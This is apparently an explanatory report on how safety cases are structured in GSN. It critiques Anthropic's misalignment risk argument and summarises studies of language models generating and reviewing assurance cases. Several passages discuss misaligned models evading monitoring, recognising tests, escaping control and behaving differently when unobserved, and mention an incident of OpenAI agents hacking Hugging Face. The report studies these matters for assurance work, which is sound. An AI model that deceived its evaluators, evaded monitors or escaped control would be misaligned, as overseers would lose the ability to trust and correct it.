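Suppose "low" means an expected harm of no more than L. The three goals under S1 (G9, G7 and G8) then show only that the total is no more than 3L. Anthropic would have to give each part a share of L, as Barrett and colleagues did for their fictional robot company. It would also need a context element to define the ratings. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions.

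Anthropic says its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but in Claim 8 it rates engineered misalignment only as "low". Mowshowitz objects that the overall rating cannot be lower than the rating of one of its parts. If "low" is a band above "very low", this objection is decisive. If "low" is only an upper limit, the two ratings are compatible, but Claim 8 as worded does not establish "very low".

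Graded words also weaken as they pass along a chain. Anthropic supports G5.1 with four steps: a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of them would probably happen where Anthropic is watching, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably prevent the harm. Each step assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. If "probably" means 80%, the whole chain has a probability of:

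0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

For the conclusion to be 80% likely, each step would have to be about 95% likely.

Another problem with claims 5 and 6 is that they estimate how likely Anthropic is to prevent harm, while the formula requires the share of harm that remains. For example, two incidents might be equally likely, with one causing 1 unit of harm and the other 99. If Anthropic always stops the small one and never the large one, it stops half the incidents, but 99% of the expected harm remains.

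The grade in Claim 4, "with less confidence than Claim 3", is of a different type. It describes Anthropic's state of mind, not the models, so it does not belong in the goal's text. The natural place for it is a separate confidence argument, which Version 3 of the standard allows. Numerical confidence methods are another option if someone can justify the numbers.

### Separate cases and partial support

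Claims 3 and 5 each have four sub-claims, and a converter would draw them identically, but only Claim 5 fits the notation well. Its sub-claims cover different cases, so Anthropic needs all four. If G5.3 failed, the other three would not make up for it.

The sub-claims of Claim 3 are mostly separate reasons to believe it. G3.2 is weak on its own, since a model that becomes misaligned naturally may behave less conspicuously than one that researchers misaligned on purpose. Anthropic became less confident in G3.2 after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In GSN, the argument for G3 fails without G3.2, although the other three reasons may still make G3 quite likely. Even all four together do not prove G3, because each only makes it more likely.

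Replacing the four reasons with three premises would bring the argument closer to GSN's logic: severe pervasive misalignment was unlikely to develop, Anthropic's checks would probably have found it, and they found none. These premises match the terms in the 2% calculation. The existing sub-claims could support them, though each sub-claim would still do so only partially.

Anthropic's earlier work shows why its arguments take this form. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a team member's account of the company's 2025 pilot report, says the team made "a few dozen little claims rather than three big ones". The team then wrote a couple of pages for each of nine pathways to explain how the evidence fitted together. The pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) warns that the general claims were not enough by themselves. A database of only the extracted claims would leave out the pathway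 explanations, which are the inferences.

Claim 6 raises a problem of dependence. Mowshowitz rejects the claim because pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has, by definition, escaped Anthropic's checks, so Anthropic is unlikely to have prevented the harm. Anthropic calls Claim 6 only "somewhat likely" and relies mainly on Claim 3. GSN gives the two goals equal standing, so a reader cannot see that the argument relies mainly on Claim 3.

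### Is the list of pathways complete?

In the press example, "All credible hazards have been identified" was an assumption. Anthropic argues for its counterpart, Claim 7, which is better practice because critics can examine the reasons. But the argument is thin. It is only that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and came up with these eight pathways.

As worded, "threat modeling is sufficient" describes the quality of Anthropic's work, but the calculation requires a claim about the models, such as "The risk through pathways not on the list is low". Careful threat modeling supports that claim but does not establish it.

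Mowshowitz accepts the list as useful but denies that ruling out eight pathways rules out everything else. Anthropic chose the pathways and then prepared for them, so its success against those eight is a poor guide to how it would handle one it didn't expect. He also objects that the threat model focuses on intentional harm, when much of the damage in OpenAI's incident was incidental to what its agents were trying to do. Anthropic could respond by adding pathways or by narrowing G0 to intentional harm.

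Drawing the connections also exposes a possible loop. Anthropic supports part of G5.3 by referring to Claim 7. If the arguments about individual pathways go under Claim 7 and rely on Claim 5, then Claim 5 supports itself. An author can avoid this by splitting Claim 7 into one goal about whether the list is complete and another about which pathways could lead to irreversible harm.

Mowshowitz's remaining objections attach to particular goals:

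| Goal | Objection |
|---|---|
| G3.4 | Models that recognize a test may undermine the assessments more than Anthropic allows, especially if they are dangerously misaligned |
| G4 | The support is mostly that Anthropic's experience suggests it |
| G5.1 | Dangerous misalignment may look like the milder kinds that Anthropic already tolerates |
| G5.3 | Anthropic has not shown that it could reliably stop a model from escaping or limit the harm afterwards |
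| G8 | Somebody could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse harm by accident |

He also observes that the narrow condition in context-dependent misalignment could be "the model is confident that nobody is testing it". Such misalignment belongs under G12, where Anthropic admits it is less confident.

### Claude's review and the missing incident

Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review the draft, which took 24 minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave the instance access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

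Claude began by disclosing that it was "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It described the section as candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Mowshowitz connects this criticism to the sub-claim in G3.4 that training has not overfitted the models to the alignment assessment. If a model has learned from the test material, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

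Claude also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was one of the most informative about model alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. The incident probably belongs under G2, since it concerns how a model behaved, but outsiders cannot tell whether it supports or undermines that goal.

A third point concerns G0. According to The Next Web, Claude wrote that senior staff had argued for and against the higher rating, which was "genuinely contested inside the company". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time.

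The review is awkward to use as evidence for the argument because the reviewer, Mythos 5, is one of the models under assessment. Citing the favorable parts in support of Claim 1 would require trusting Mythos 5 not to deceive, which is much of what Claim 1 is meant to establish. GSN's rule against loops does not prohibit this circularity, because the review would appear as an ordinary solution with no outgoing connections. The criticisms are easier to accept, since employees can check them against the company's records.

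GSN also has no standard symbol for evidence that the reader isn't allowed to see. A circle labeled "Redacted incident report" looks like any other solution. A claim database could record who has access to each item. A public version of the diagram could then replace the hidden evidence with a goal such as "An outside reviewer with access found that the redacted evidence supports the claim", with the published review as its solution. Anthropic planned to give some external reviewers the text redacted from its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, so their reviews could have supported such a goal.

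### What outside reviewers have said

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of these reports, but it had not requested one when Anthropic published the August report, according to The Next Web. The report did include some outside testing by a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. That result is relevant to the detection step under G5.1.

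METR has reviewed Anthropic's earlier arguments in more depth. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk from the company's models that summer was very low but not fully negligible. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and agreed with the assessment. It also commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

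METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the Opus 4.6 report, describes the evidence as generally clearly represented but says more analysis would help in some places.

Neither review can directly support G0, because both concern older models. They are relevant to G3.1, the claim that the new models are unlikely to be pervasively misaligned, which is based on earlier models' behavior. An author could cite METR's reviews under G3.1 as outside support for what Anthropic reported about those earlier models, but would still need a separate goal stating that Mythos 5 and Model 2 resemble the earlier models closely enough. METR's reviews do not establish that resemblance.

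METR was more critical of another part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk from automated research and development was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had cited a survey about model use, but METR considered the results little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. This objection affects none of the goals from G0 to G15, because automated research has its own argument. In a diagram of that argument, a reviewer would attach the objection to the connection between the survey and the goal above it, since the survey can accurately record people's answers without showing that the risk is low.

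## How well language models build goal structures

A program can draw a GSN diagram from a complete claim table, but somebody has to write the goals and decide how they connect. Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups tested whether language models could do both. Given a pattern or an example to follow, the models usually wrote plausible goals in roughly the right format, but they connected the goals less reliably.

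These experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and small open models such as Llama-3-8B. All are much weaker than the models available in December 2026, so the scores do not measure what current models can do.

### GPT-4 and two small safety cases

In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues first asked GPT-4 nineteen questions about GSN. Two graduate students scored the answers from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (inaccurate), and the average was 1.44. GPT-4 got most of the connection rules right, but its answers put assumptions in angled brackets and justifications in square brackets, whereas GSN draws both as ovals.

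The team, based at York University in Toronto, then asked GPT-4 to recreate two published safety cases. One has nine elements and is meant to show that an X-ray machine cannot give people too much radiation. The other has 14 elements and concerns a machine-learning component that uses the sound of a car's tires to detect whether the road is dry. Each prompt included facts about the system, GSN's rules with an example, both, or neither. GPT-4 answered each prompt four times, producing 32 safety cases.

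Three people rated each generated case against the published one (the reference case) on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). A program also calculated the cosine similarity between the two cases by turning each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and measuring how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A score of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

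| Added to the prompt | Tire noise: human rating | Tire noise: cosine | X-ray: human rating | X-ray: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 0.87 |
| Facts about the system | 2.8 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| GSN rules and an example | 3.25 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 0.82 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 0.90 |

On average, the raters found the cases moderately correct. For the tire component, the extra information raised the human rating by one point, while cosine similarity barely changed. For the X-ray machine, supplying both kinds of information did not improve the human rating.

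The raters also judged whether the generated elements were reasonable, even if the reference case did not contain them. The averages were 2.69 for the tire component and 2.31 for the X-ray machine, where 2 means "mostly reasonable" and 3 "moderately reasonable". In one X-ray case, GPT-4 added a goal about complying with safety standards and supported it with "Compliance certification documents". Sivakumar and colleagues counted this as a valid addition that an engineer might have missed. The goal is sensible, but the prompt contained no facts about the machine and so no evidence that the certificates existed. An engineer could treat the addition as a reminder to look for them, but a reader who saw only the finished diagram would assume that somebody already had them.

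### Filling in argument patterns

A model has less to invent if it starts from an argument pattern. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) gave patterns for four systems to GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The systems were ACAS Xu, which prevents drone collisions; BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle; a medical infusion pump; and an instant messaging server. For each system, the team had a human-built reference case based on the same pattern.

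The researchers first rewrote each pattern as a list of statements. In their format, part of the refund template for an online store would look like this:

```
Goal(G3, No single refund exceeds the local limit)
Goal(G8, The payment system rejects any refund above {limit} in {country})
HasPlaceholder(G8)
HasMultiplicity(G3, [G8], 1 of *)
```

The last line means that one G3 can have any number of G8 goals beneath it. The prompt contained the pattern and an explanation of the statements. Depending on the experiment, it also contained a completed example, information about the system, or an introduction to GSN. The model then wrote the finished argument as a text outline, and a program compared it with the reference case. Each model repeated each task five times.

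The team used three measures of similarity. "Exact match" compares characters and, despite its name, gives partial credit. BLEU counts shared words and short phrases, and cosine similarity is intended to compare meaning. All three give 1 for identical texts.

When the models received only a one-sentence request, with no pattern, their median scores were at most 0.05 for exact match and 0.23 for cosine similarity. The table gives GPT-4o's median scores with a pattern. "Full prompt" means the pattern, a completed example and information about the system, the combination that Odu and colleagues found best overall.

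| System | Exact match, pattern only | Exact match, full prompt | Cosine, pattern only | Cosine, full prompt | Human rating, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| BlueROV2 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| Infusion pump | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| Messaging server | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 2.7 |

Two of the paper's authors rated the cases from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable), and the human rating is the average of their scores. GPT-4o averaged 2.75 across the four systems and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 3.05. The two raters agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.69 (1 would mean they ranked the cases in the same order).

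GPT-4o scored 0.82 for exact match on ACAS Xu with no information about the system except its name. It could do this because much of the reference case repeats the pattern word for word. The published case covered only part of the pattern, and the researchers completed the rest by replacing "System" with "ACAS Xu". A high score here shows that the model can copy a pattern and insert a name, which is useful but isn't safety analysis.

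The measures also give conflicting results. Adding an example and system information raised cosine similarity for all four systems but lowered exact match for three of them. Changing the example had an even larger effect on exact match. GPT-4o's exact match score on BlueROV2 was 0.65 when the example was a system for diagnosing eye disease and 0.20 when it was ACAS Xu, although cosine similarity stayed at about 0.88.

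Repeated branches caused many of the mismatches. The BlueROV2 pattern allows any number of goals about hazards. The reference case has 24 elements, including three hazard goals, two of which its human authors left undeveloped. In one comparison, GPT-4 Turbo wrote only one hazard goal and produced 18 elements in total. GPT-4o wrote all three, developed the two undeveloped ones, and produced 42 elements. Similarity scores penalize both padding and improvements, so somebody would have to read GPT-4o's extra branches to find out which they were.

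The reference cases may also have been in the models' training data, since all of them were published before the models' 2023 training cutoff. Odu and colleagues hoped to reduce this problem by rewriting the patterns in a format that was not in the training data. This changes the input, but a model could still have memorized parts of the reference cases.

### From generated text to a diagram with SmartGSN

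The models wrote text, so the researchers used SmartGSN, a prototype web tool that converts structured prose into an editable GSN diagram. The same group later described SmartGSN as automating the whole pattern-filling method, so a user can generate a case and draw it in one place.

The prompts told the models to show each element's level with dashes. In that format, part of the refund argument would be:

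```
- G5: The rate is under 0.1% in conversations like those in the test
-- G6: The test recorded no unauthorized refunds
-- G7: The test would have recorded any unauthorized refund
```

Both G6 and G7 support G5. If the model added one extra dash before G7, G7 would support G6 instead, and the diagram would still look tidy. An outline also has to repeat any shared goal or solution. A claim database with an inference table avoids both problems.

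### Recreating a safety case for Baidu Apollo

Baidu Apollo is an open-source system for self-driving cars. One of its components predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case for this component by hand in 2025 and then asked GPT-4o to write one.

The human team began with a hazard analysis. They listed five functions of the component, such as assigning a priority to each obstacle, and considered what would happen if the component performed each one wrongly. This led to four safety goals, including one about preventing collisions at intersections. The team then filled in three patterns from AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning. After two of the authors reviewed the draft, the finished case had 38 elements, including 15 goals, six strategies and five solutions.

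GPT-4o attempted the task five times with a full prompt and five times with only a short request:

| Prompt | Exact match | BLEU | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, example, GSN rules and system information | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Short request only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The full prompt included material that the team had produced while writing the reference case. GPT-4o therefore started after people had done the hazard analysis and derived the requirements, which demand the most expertise. It could assemble their results into a similar argument, but the experiment doesn't show that it could have found the hazards.

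Odu and colleagues also asked whether a language model could outperform human experts at this task. Similarity scores cannot show this, because a copy of the experts' work would receive the highest possible score. The researchers planned to have people assess the generated cases later.

### Training a small model to write GSN

Another approach is to train a model for this job alone. Zambou Zambou (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments*, a master's thesis at the German Aerospace Center, did this with Llama-3-8B. The training data came from other models:

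1. ChatGPT listed 1,000 names of safety-critical systems.
2. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, wrote a system description and a safety analysis for each name.
3. The larger model then turned each analysis into a safety case in XML, a text format in which labeled elements sit inside one another.
4. Zambou Zambou trained Llama-3-8B on these pairs, so that it would learn to produce the safety case from the analysis.

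A desktop program reads the XML and draws the diagram.

No safety engineer wrote any of the training examples, so Llama-3-8B could easily learn to repeat the larger model's mistakes. The thesis's sample file, for a car's collision avoidance system, contains several errors. One goal reads "Detect obstacles accurately", which is an instruction, so it cannot be true or false. Another goal is that the car brakes in time, but the assumption attached to it is that the braking response time meets requirements, which is most of what the argument is supposed to establish. Two different solutions also share the identifier E2.

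Zambou Zambou tested the trained model on the boarding, control and communication systems of U-SHIFT, the center's experimental self-driving vehicle. ChatGPT wrote the safety analysis for each system, based on an existing document about the whole vehicle. Zambou Zambou then checked each generated case for a suitable top goal, the right context, goals for each subsystem and each hazard, and references to the relevant standards.

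The model passed 12 of the 15 checks, partly passed one and failed two. All three shortfalls concerned references to standards, which were vague or missing. Some of the grading was lenient. The analysis of the communication system listed five hazards, but the results list only three goals about hazards, and the case still passed. Unless one goal covered several hazards, the model left some out, which is a worse fault in a safety case than failing to name a standard.

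The model handled one subsystem at a time because a safety case for the whole vehicle might have been too long for it to process. Zambou Zambou concludes that the model's output can never be fully trusted and that qualified experts must review it.

### Why similarity to a reference case is a weak test

Two sentences can be almost identical and mean opposite things. Compare "The payment system rejects any refund above $200" with "The payment system accepts any refund above $200". Each has eight different words, and they share seven. If a program represents each sentence by its word counts, the cosine similarity is:

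7 / (√8 × √8) = 0.875

More advanced methods compare meanings as well as words, but they can still give a high score to a sentence that would ruin the argument.

A good argument can also receive a low score if it differs from the reference. Two engineers might divide the same top goal differently, one by hazard and the other by component, and both could be right. The hazard analysis for Baidu Apollo considered only wrong predictions, not late ones. If GPT-4o had added a goal about late predictions, the case might have become safer but less similar to the reference.

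The Apollo reference case may contain errors too, and Apollo's developers had not reviewed it. One requirement behind the case is that the component predict an obstacle's future position with an average error of one millimeter. No system could do that for a pedestrian who might stop or turn, yet a model would score higher for repeating the requirement.

The score also depends heavily on how the cases are compared. Sivakumar and colleagues compared whole documents and reported cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.89. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared the same generated cases element by element and reported an average similarity of 0.04.

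Reference cases are still useful because a program can compare hundreds of outputs with them overnight, while human raters take longer and may disagree. Researchers can also use the same reference to compare two prompts or two models. The scores distinguish complete failures from plausible drafts, as when a pattern raised exact match on ACAS Xu from 0.04 to about 0.8.

Reference cases are most useful as checklists. If experts identified a hazard that is missing from the model's argument, a reviewer has a specific omission to investigate. The reviewer would learn much more from a list of the goals found in only one of the two cases than from a single score of 0.82.

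### Turning safety cases into graphs

Text similarity doesn't measure the connections between elements, so Ikhwantri and Marijan studied those directly. They collected 46 human-written cases and took 217 machine-written ones from the experiments by Sivakumar's and Odu's teams. The available data contained the text of the elements but not the connections, so they had GPT-4o add the connections in a separate step. Any unusual connections may therefore come from that step and not from the model that wrote the goals.

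Each case became a graph, with its elements as nodes and the connections between them as links. BERT, an older language model, converted the text of each node into a vector. A graph neural network then combined each node's vector with those of its neighbors, so the vector for a goal reflected both its own text and the text of the elements around it.

To predict whether node i should link to node j, the network calculates:

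p = σ(hᵢᵀ W hⱼ)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the two vectors, W is a table of weights that the network learns, and σ converts the result into a probability.

Ikhwantri and Marijan tested the networks on real links and an equal number of unlinked pairs. They measured the results with ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen real link receives a higher score than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the scores on human-written cases after three kinds of training:

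| Network | Trained on human-written cases | Trained on machine-written cases | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.687 | 0.490 | 0.599 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.796 | 0.636 | 0.768 |
| GAT | 0.704 | 0.513 | 0.609 |
| UniGraph | 0.855 | 0.667 | 0.868 |
| Average | 0.760 | 0.577 | 0.711 |

The average of 0.760 means that the networks ranked a real link above an unlinked pair about three times in four. UniGraph's score fell from 0.855 to 0.677 without the part that combines neighboring nodes, so the connections mattered. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, scored below 0.6 when asked directly whether two elements were linked, though a current frontier model might do far better.

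Networks trained only on machine-written cases did poorly on human-written ones. Ikhwantri and Marijan report that adding machine-written cases to the training data helps, and training on both kinds did work better than training on machine-written cases alone. But compared with training on human-written cases alone, adding machine-written cases lowered the scores of three networks and raised UniGraph's by only 0.013, less than the variation between runs.

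These results may not carry over to GSN, because 39 of the 46 human-written cases are "safety trees" for drones, a different format. A score of 0.76 is also too low for drawing connections automatically. A human-written case in the test set has about 24 elements and 23 links, which leaves 529 ordered pairs without a link. If a network accepted 80% of the real links and 20% of the other pairs, it would produce about 18 correct links and 106 false ones. Such a network would be more useful for flagging existing connections that look unusual.

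### Telling machine-written cases from human-written ones

In a second experiment, the networks had to decide whether a person or a language model had written a case. Ikhwantri and Marijan measured this with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cases labeled "machine-written" that really were, and recall is the share of machine-written cases that the network found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

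The average F1 was 0.94, only slightly above the 0.92 that a program would get by labeling every case "machine-written". The test set had 61 machine-written cases and only 11 human-written ones, so that program would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 61/72. The results of the two best networks are more convincing, with an F1 of 0.98 and about 70 of the 72 cases labeled correctly, compared with 61 for the program.

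Even the best networks may have relied on a case's subject or format rather than on how it was argued. Most of the human-written cases were drone safety trees, while the machine-written ones were all in GSN format. The text of the elements also influenced the networks' decisions more than the links did.

Comparing the machine-written cases directly with the reference cases is a better test of their connections. Ikhwantri and Marijan paired each human-written element with the most similar machine-written one, then checked whether the pairs were connected in the same way. The F1 score for connections, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.18 for the cases from Sivakumar's team and 0.50 for those from Odu's team, whose models had patterns to follow. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that language models reproduce content more reliably than structure. Their evidence about content is weak, because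 their formula requires no minimum similarity and can count two unrelated sentences as a match. Bad matches may also explain some of the disagreement about connections.

Readers of a generated diagram should still check the arrows as carefully as the boxes. Suppose a model moved G7 in the refund argument, "The test would have recorded any unauthorized refund", from G5 to G3, the goal about the $200 limit. Every box would still contain a sensible claim, and every arrow would be valid GSN. But G5 would now rest on the test having recorded no unauthorized refunds, with nothing to show that it could have recorded one, and G3 would have an extra supporting goal unrelated to the size of refunds.

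### Four kinds of error

A single score hides the difference between a mislabeled element and a missing certificate. It is more useful to count four kinds of error separately:

| Kind of error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | GPT-4 Turbo used "S" for both strategies and solutions, and added an element called "Inference", which GSN does not have | A program checks the types, identifiers and connections |
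| Wording | A goal reads "Detect obstacles accurately" | A program or a person checks whether the text can be true or false |
| Linkage | A goal about the test supports a claim about the size of refunds | A person asks whether the lower goals establish the higher one |
| Evidence | A solution cites certificates that nobody has seen | A person opens the document and compares it with the goal |

Most of these experiments measured wording, or a mixture of wording and syntax. Only Ikhwantri and Marijan scored the connections separately. None of the studies reports opening the cited evidence to see whether it supported the goals.

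Stronger models will probably help most with syntax, where software can already reject bad output and trigger another attempt. They should also write clearer goals. Their effect on linkage is harder to predict. GPT-5.6 Sol divided claims well in King and colleagues' software tests, but the judges were other language models, not safety engineers, and the tasks were much narrower than a safety case.

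Evidence errors depend partly on what the model has access to. A model given only the name of an X-ray machine has no information about which certificates exist, however capable it is. A fair test of a current model would give it the files the engineers had before anyone analyzed the hazards. Reviewers who did not know which cases were machine-written would count the errors of each kind and record every hazard that the model or the engineers had missed.

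## Checking a machine-generated argument

The faults in a generated argument range from an illegal connection, which software can find immediately, to a missing hazard, which people may never notice. It makes sense to run the easiest checks first, so that reviewers don't waste time debating a claim whose evidence doesn't exist.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|
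| Legal syntax | The elements and connections follow GSN's rules | Yes |
| Working evidence pointer | The cited document and section exist | Yes, if it has access to the files |
| Evidence supports its claim | The cited section shows what the goal above it states | Partly: a language model can compare the two texts, but it makes mistakes |
| Supporting goals suffice | The parent goal follows from the goals and assumptions that support it | Partly: a model can look for counterexamples, and a proof checker can test claims written in logic |
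| Nothing important left out | Reviewers looked for omissions and found none, which doesn't prove that there are none | Partly: software can compare the argument with known hazards and incidents |

### A fragment that passes three checks and fails the fourth

Suppose the online store wants to add a goal to the refund argument, G12, about staff reviewing refunds. A language model writes this support for it:

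- Goal G12: Staff review every refund before the store pays it out
  - Goal G13: The store holds every refund for 24 hours before paying it out
    - Solution Sn4: Payment audit, section 3
  - Goal G14: Staff review every refund within 48 hours of its issue
    - Solution Sn5: Review log

Every connection is legal and both documents exist. A reviewer who opens them finds that the audit confirms the 24-hour hold and that the log contains no review later than 48 hours. But if staff review a refund after 30 hours, the store has already paid it. So G13 and G14 can both be true while G12 is false. The store could fix this by holding each refund until staff have reviewed it.

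The fragment may also omit something. Suppose that a restart of the payment system in March released 40 refunds early. If the fragment doesn't mention this, a reviewer who has only the audit and the log can't discover it. Access matters for models too. Claude could object to the redaction of an incident from Anthropic's risk report because it had seen the company's internal records.

A proof checker would catch the mismatch between 24 and 48 hours if somebody first translated the goals into logic. Robin Bloomfield, one of CAE's developers, tested whether a language model could do this translation. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) reports that Gemini Pro converted 285 claims from real safety cases into short logical statements, but changed or lost the meaning of 36 of them (13%), often by dropping qualifiers. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political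 complexities" became "complexities".

Bloomfield also had the model translate its statements back into English so a person could compare them with the originals. This exposed lost details, but it is a weaker test of whether the logic is right. If the model turns "assessment performed" into "assessment adequate" and then translates that faithfully, the error can remain after both translations.

### The standard's staged review

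The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends reviewing an argument in stages of increasing difficulty. A reviewer who finds serious problems at one stage can stop and return the argument to its author.

1. **Argument comprehension.** The reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, context, assumptions and evidence. In a long written report this can amount to "industrial archaeology", but in a GSN diagram it should take little effort.
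2. **Well-formedness.** The reviewer looks for loops, unsupported claims and disconnected fragments. Software can do much of this.
3. **Expressive sufficiency.** The reviewer asks whether the author has explained enough for a reader to follow the argument, and may request another strategy or context element.
4. **Argument criticism and defeat.** The reviewer judges whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough to support the conclusion.
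5. **Auditing the evidence.** The reviewer confirms that each item exists, supports its claim and comes from competent people or reliable tools. The reviewer also considers facts that the author left out.

For a machine-generated argument, it is better to check the evidence pointers before reviewing the inferences. A program can test every pointer in seconds, so reviewers don't spend time criticizing an inference from a document that the model invented.

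The working group lists six attributes to consider in the criticism stage. Most of the examples below come from the refund argument:

| Attribute | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the support cover the whole conclusion? | The test included no forged receipts |
| Dependency | Are the items of support really independent? | G8 and G9 both rely on one section of the payment audit |
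| Definition | Is the scope too narrow or too broad? | "The system is safe on Tuesdays", the working group's own example |
| Directness | Does the evidence address the claim itself? | Testers followed a good procedure, but nobody reports the results |
| Relevance | Is the evidence about the right thing? | The testers used version 3.1 of the assistant, but the claim is about version 3.2 |
| Robustness | Would a small change overturn the conclusion? | The upper bound is 0.0998% and the limit is 0.1% |

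An author can act on the review comment "lack of coverage" but not on "insufficient argument". Similarly, asking a model reviewer to name the attribute, the goal and the missing case should produce more useful criticism than asking it for a score.

### Language models as reviewers

In November 2025, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested whether language models could carry out every stage except the evidence audit. They wrote rules that told a model how to report each problem it found. In their format, a review of the fragment above might contain:

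```
Issue(G12, Staff review every refund before the store pays it out)
Description(I1, G12, A review after 30 hours would come too late)
Suggest(I1, G12, Hold each refund until staff have reviewed it)
```

The researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four human-written safety and security cases, using three prompts. The shortest prompt named and described the review stage, the next added the reporting rules, and the fullest also included an example of a human review. Each model reviewed each case five times for each stage and prompt, which produced 960 reviews.

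The models also scored the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their averages were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they disagreed about individual cases. Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and in nine of 12 comparisons it was negative, which means the models agreed less than they would by chance. A developer who accepted any case that scored below 3 would therefore accept different cases depending on the model.

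One of the researchers then rated all 960 reviews for informativeness (whether the review explained its points concretely), coherence (whether it was free of invented or nonsensical statements) and usefulness to the case's author. On these scales 1 is best and 5 is worst. With the fullest prompt, DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall average, 1.95, followed by GPT-4.1 with 2.19, GPT-4o with 2.49 and Gemini with 2.53. The table breaks down DeepSeek-R1's result:

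| Review stage | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument comprehension | 1.3 | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Well-formedness | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Expressive sufficiency | 1.25 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Argument criticism and defeat | 1.1 | 2.15 | 3.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 explained its criticisms clearly, but they were only moderately useful outside the well-formedness stage. At that stage, though, an ordinary program can do most of the checking more reliably. None of the models consistently found every duplicate identifier or every undeveloped goal, although a few lines of code can find both.

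Duplicate identifiers also caused errors in the models' reviews. In the safety case for a pump that delivers pain medication, two different goals had the identifier G3. Gemini reported that both lacked support, but only one did. In the expressive sufficiency stage, models often objected to documents that the case mentioned but the researchers had not supplied. A model needs those documents to judge whether the objection is fair.

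Nobody had a list of the real flaws in the four cases, so the ratings don't show what share of the flaws the models found. A better test would plant known faults, such as the mismatch between 24 and 48 hours, and count how many a model finds and how many false alarms it raises. It should also use current models.

### Asking for doubts

A reviewer can also ask a model for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming argument recorded their defeaters by hand. An account from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, suggests why the method works.

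QNX wrote six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For its 2018 certification, the company used eliminative argumentation, in which engineers write down their doubts and try to eliminate them. Hobbs (2019) reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* that this uncovered more than 20 problems that the company had missed.

The change in wording seems to have mattered. Engineers had always answered yes when asked whether programmers published the results of an automatic code check with every change. But when asked to think of an occasion when this did not happen, some remembered that programmers sometimes revised their code without publishing new results. These engineers had worried about this for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report. Hobbs acknowledges that an ordinary audit could have found this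 problem. QNX had no comparison group, so a fresh conventional review might also have found some of the other problems.

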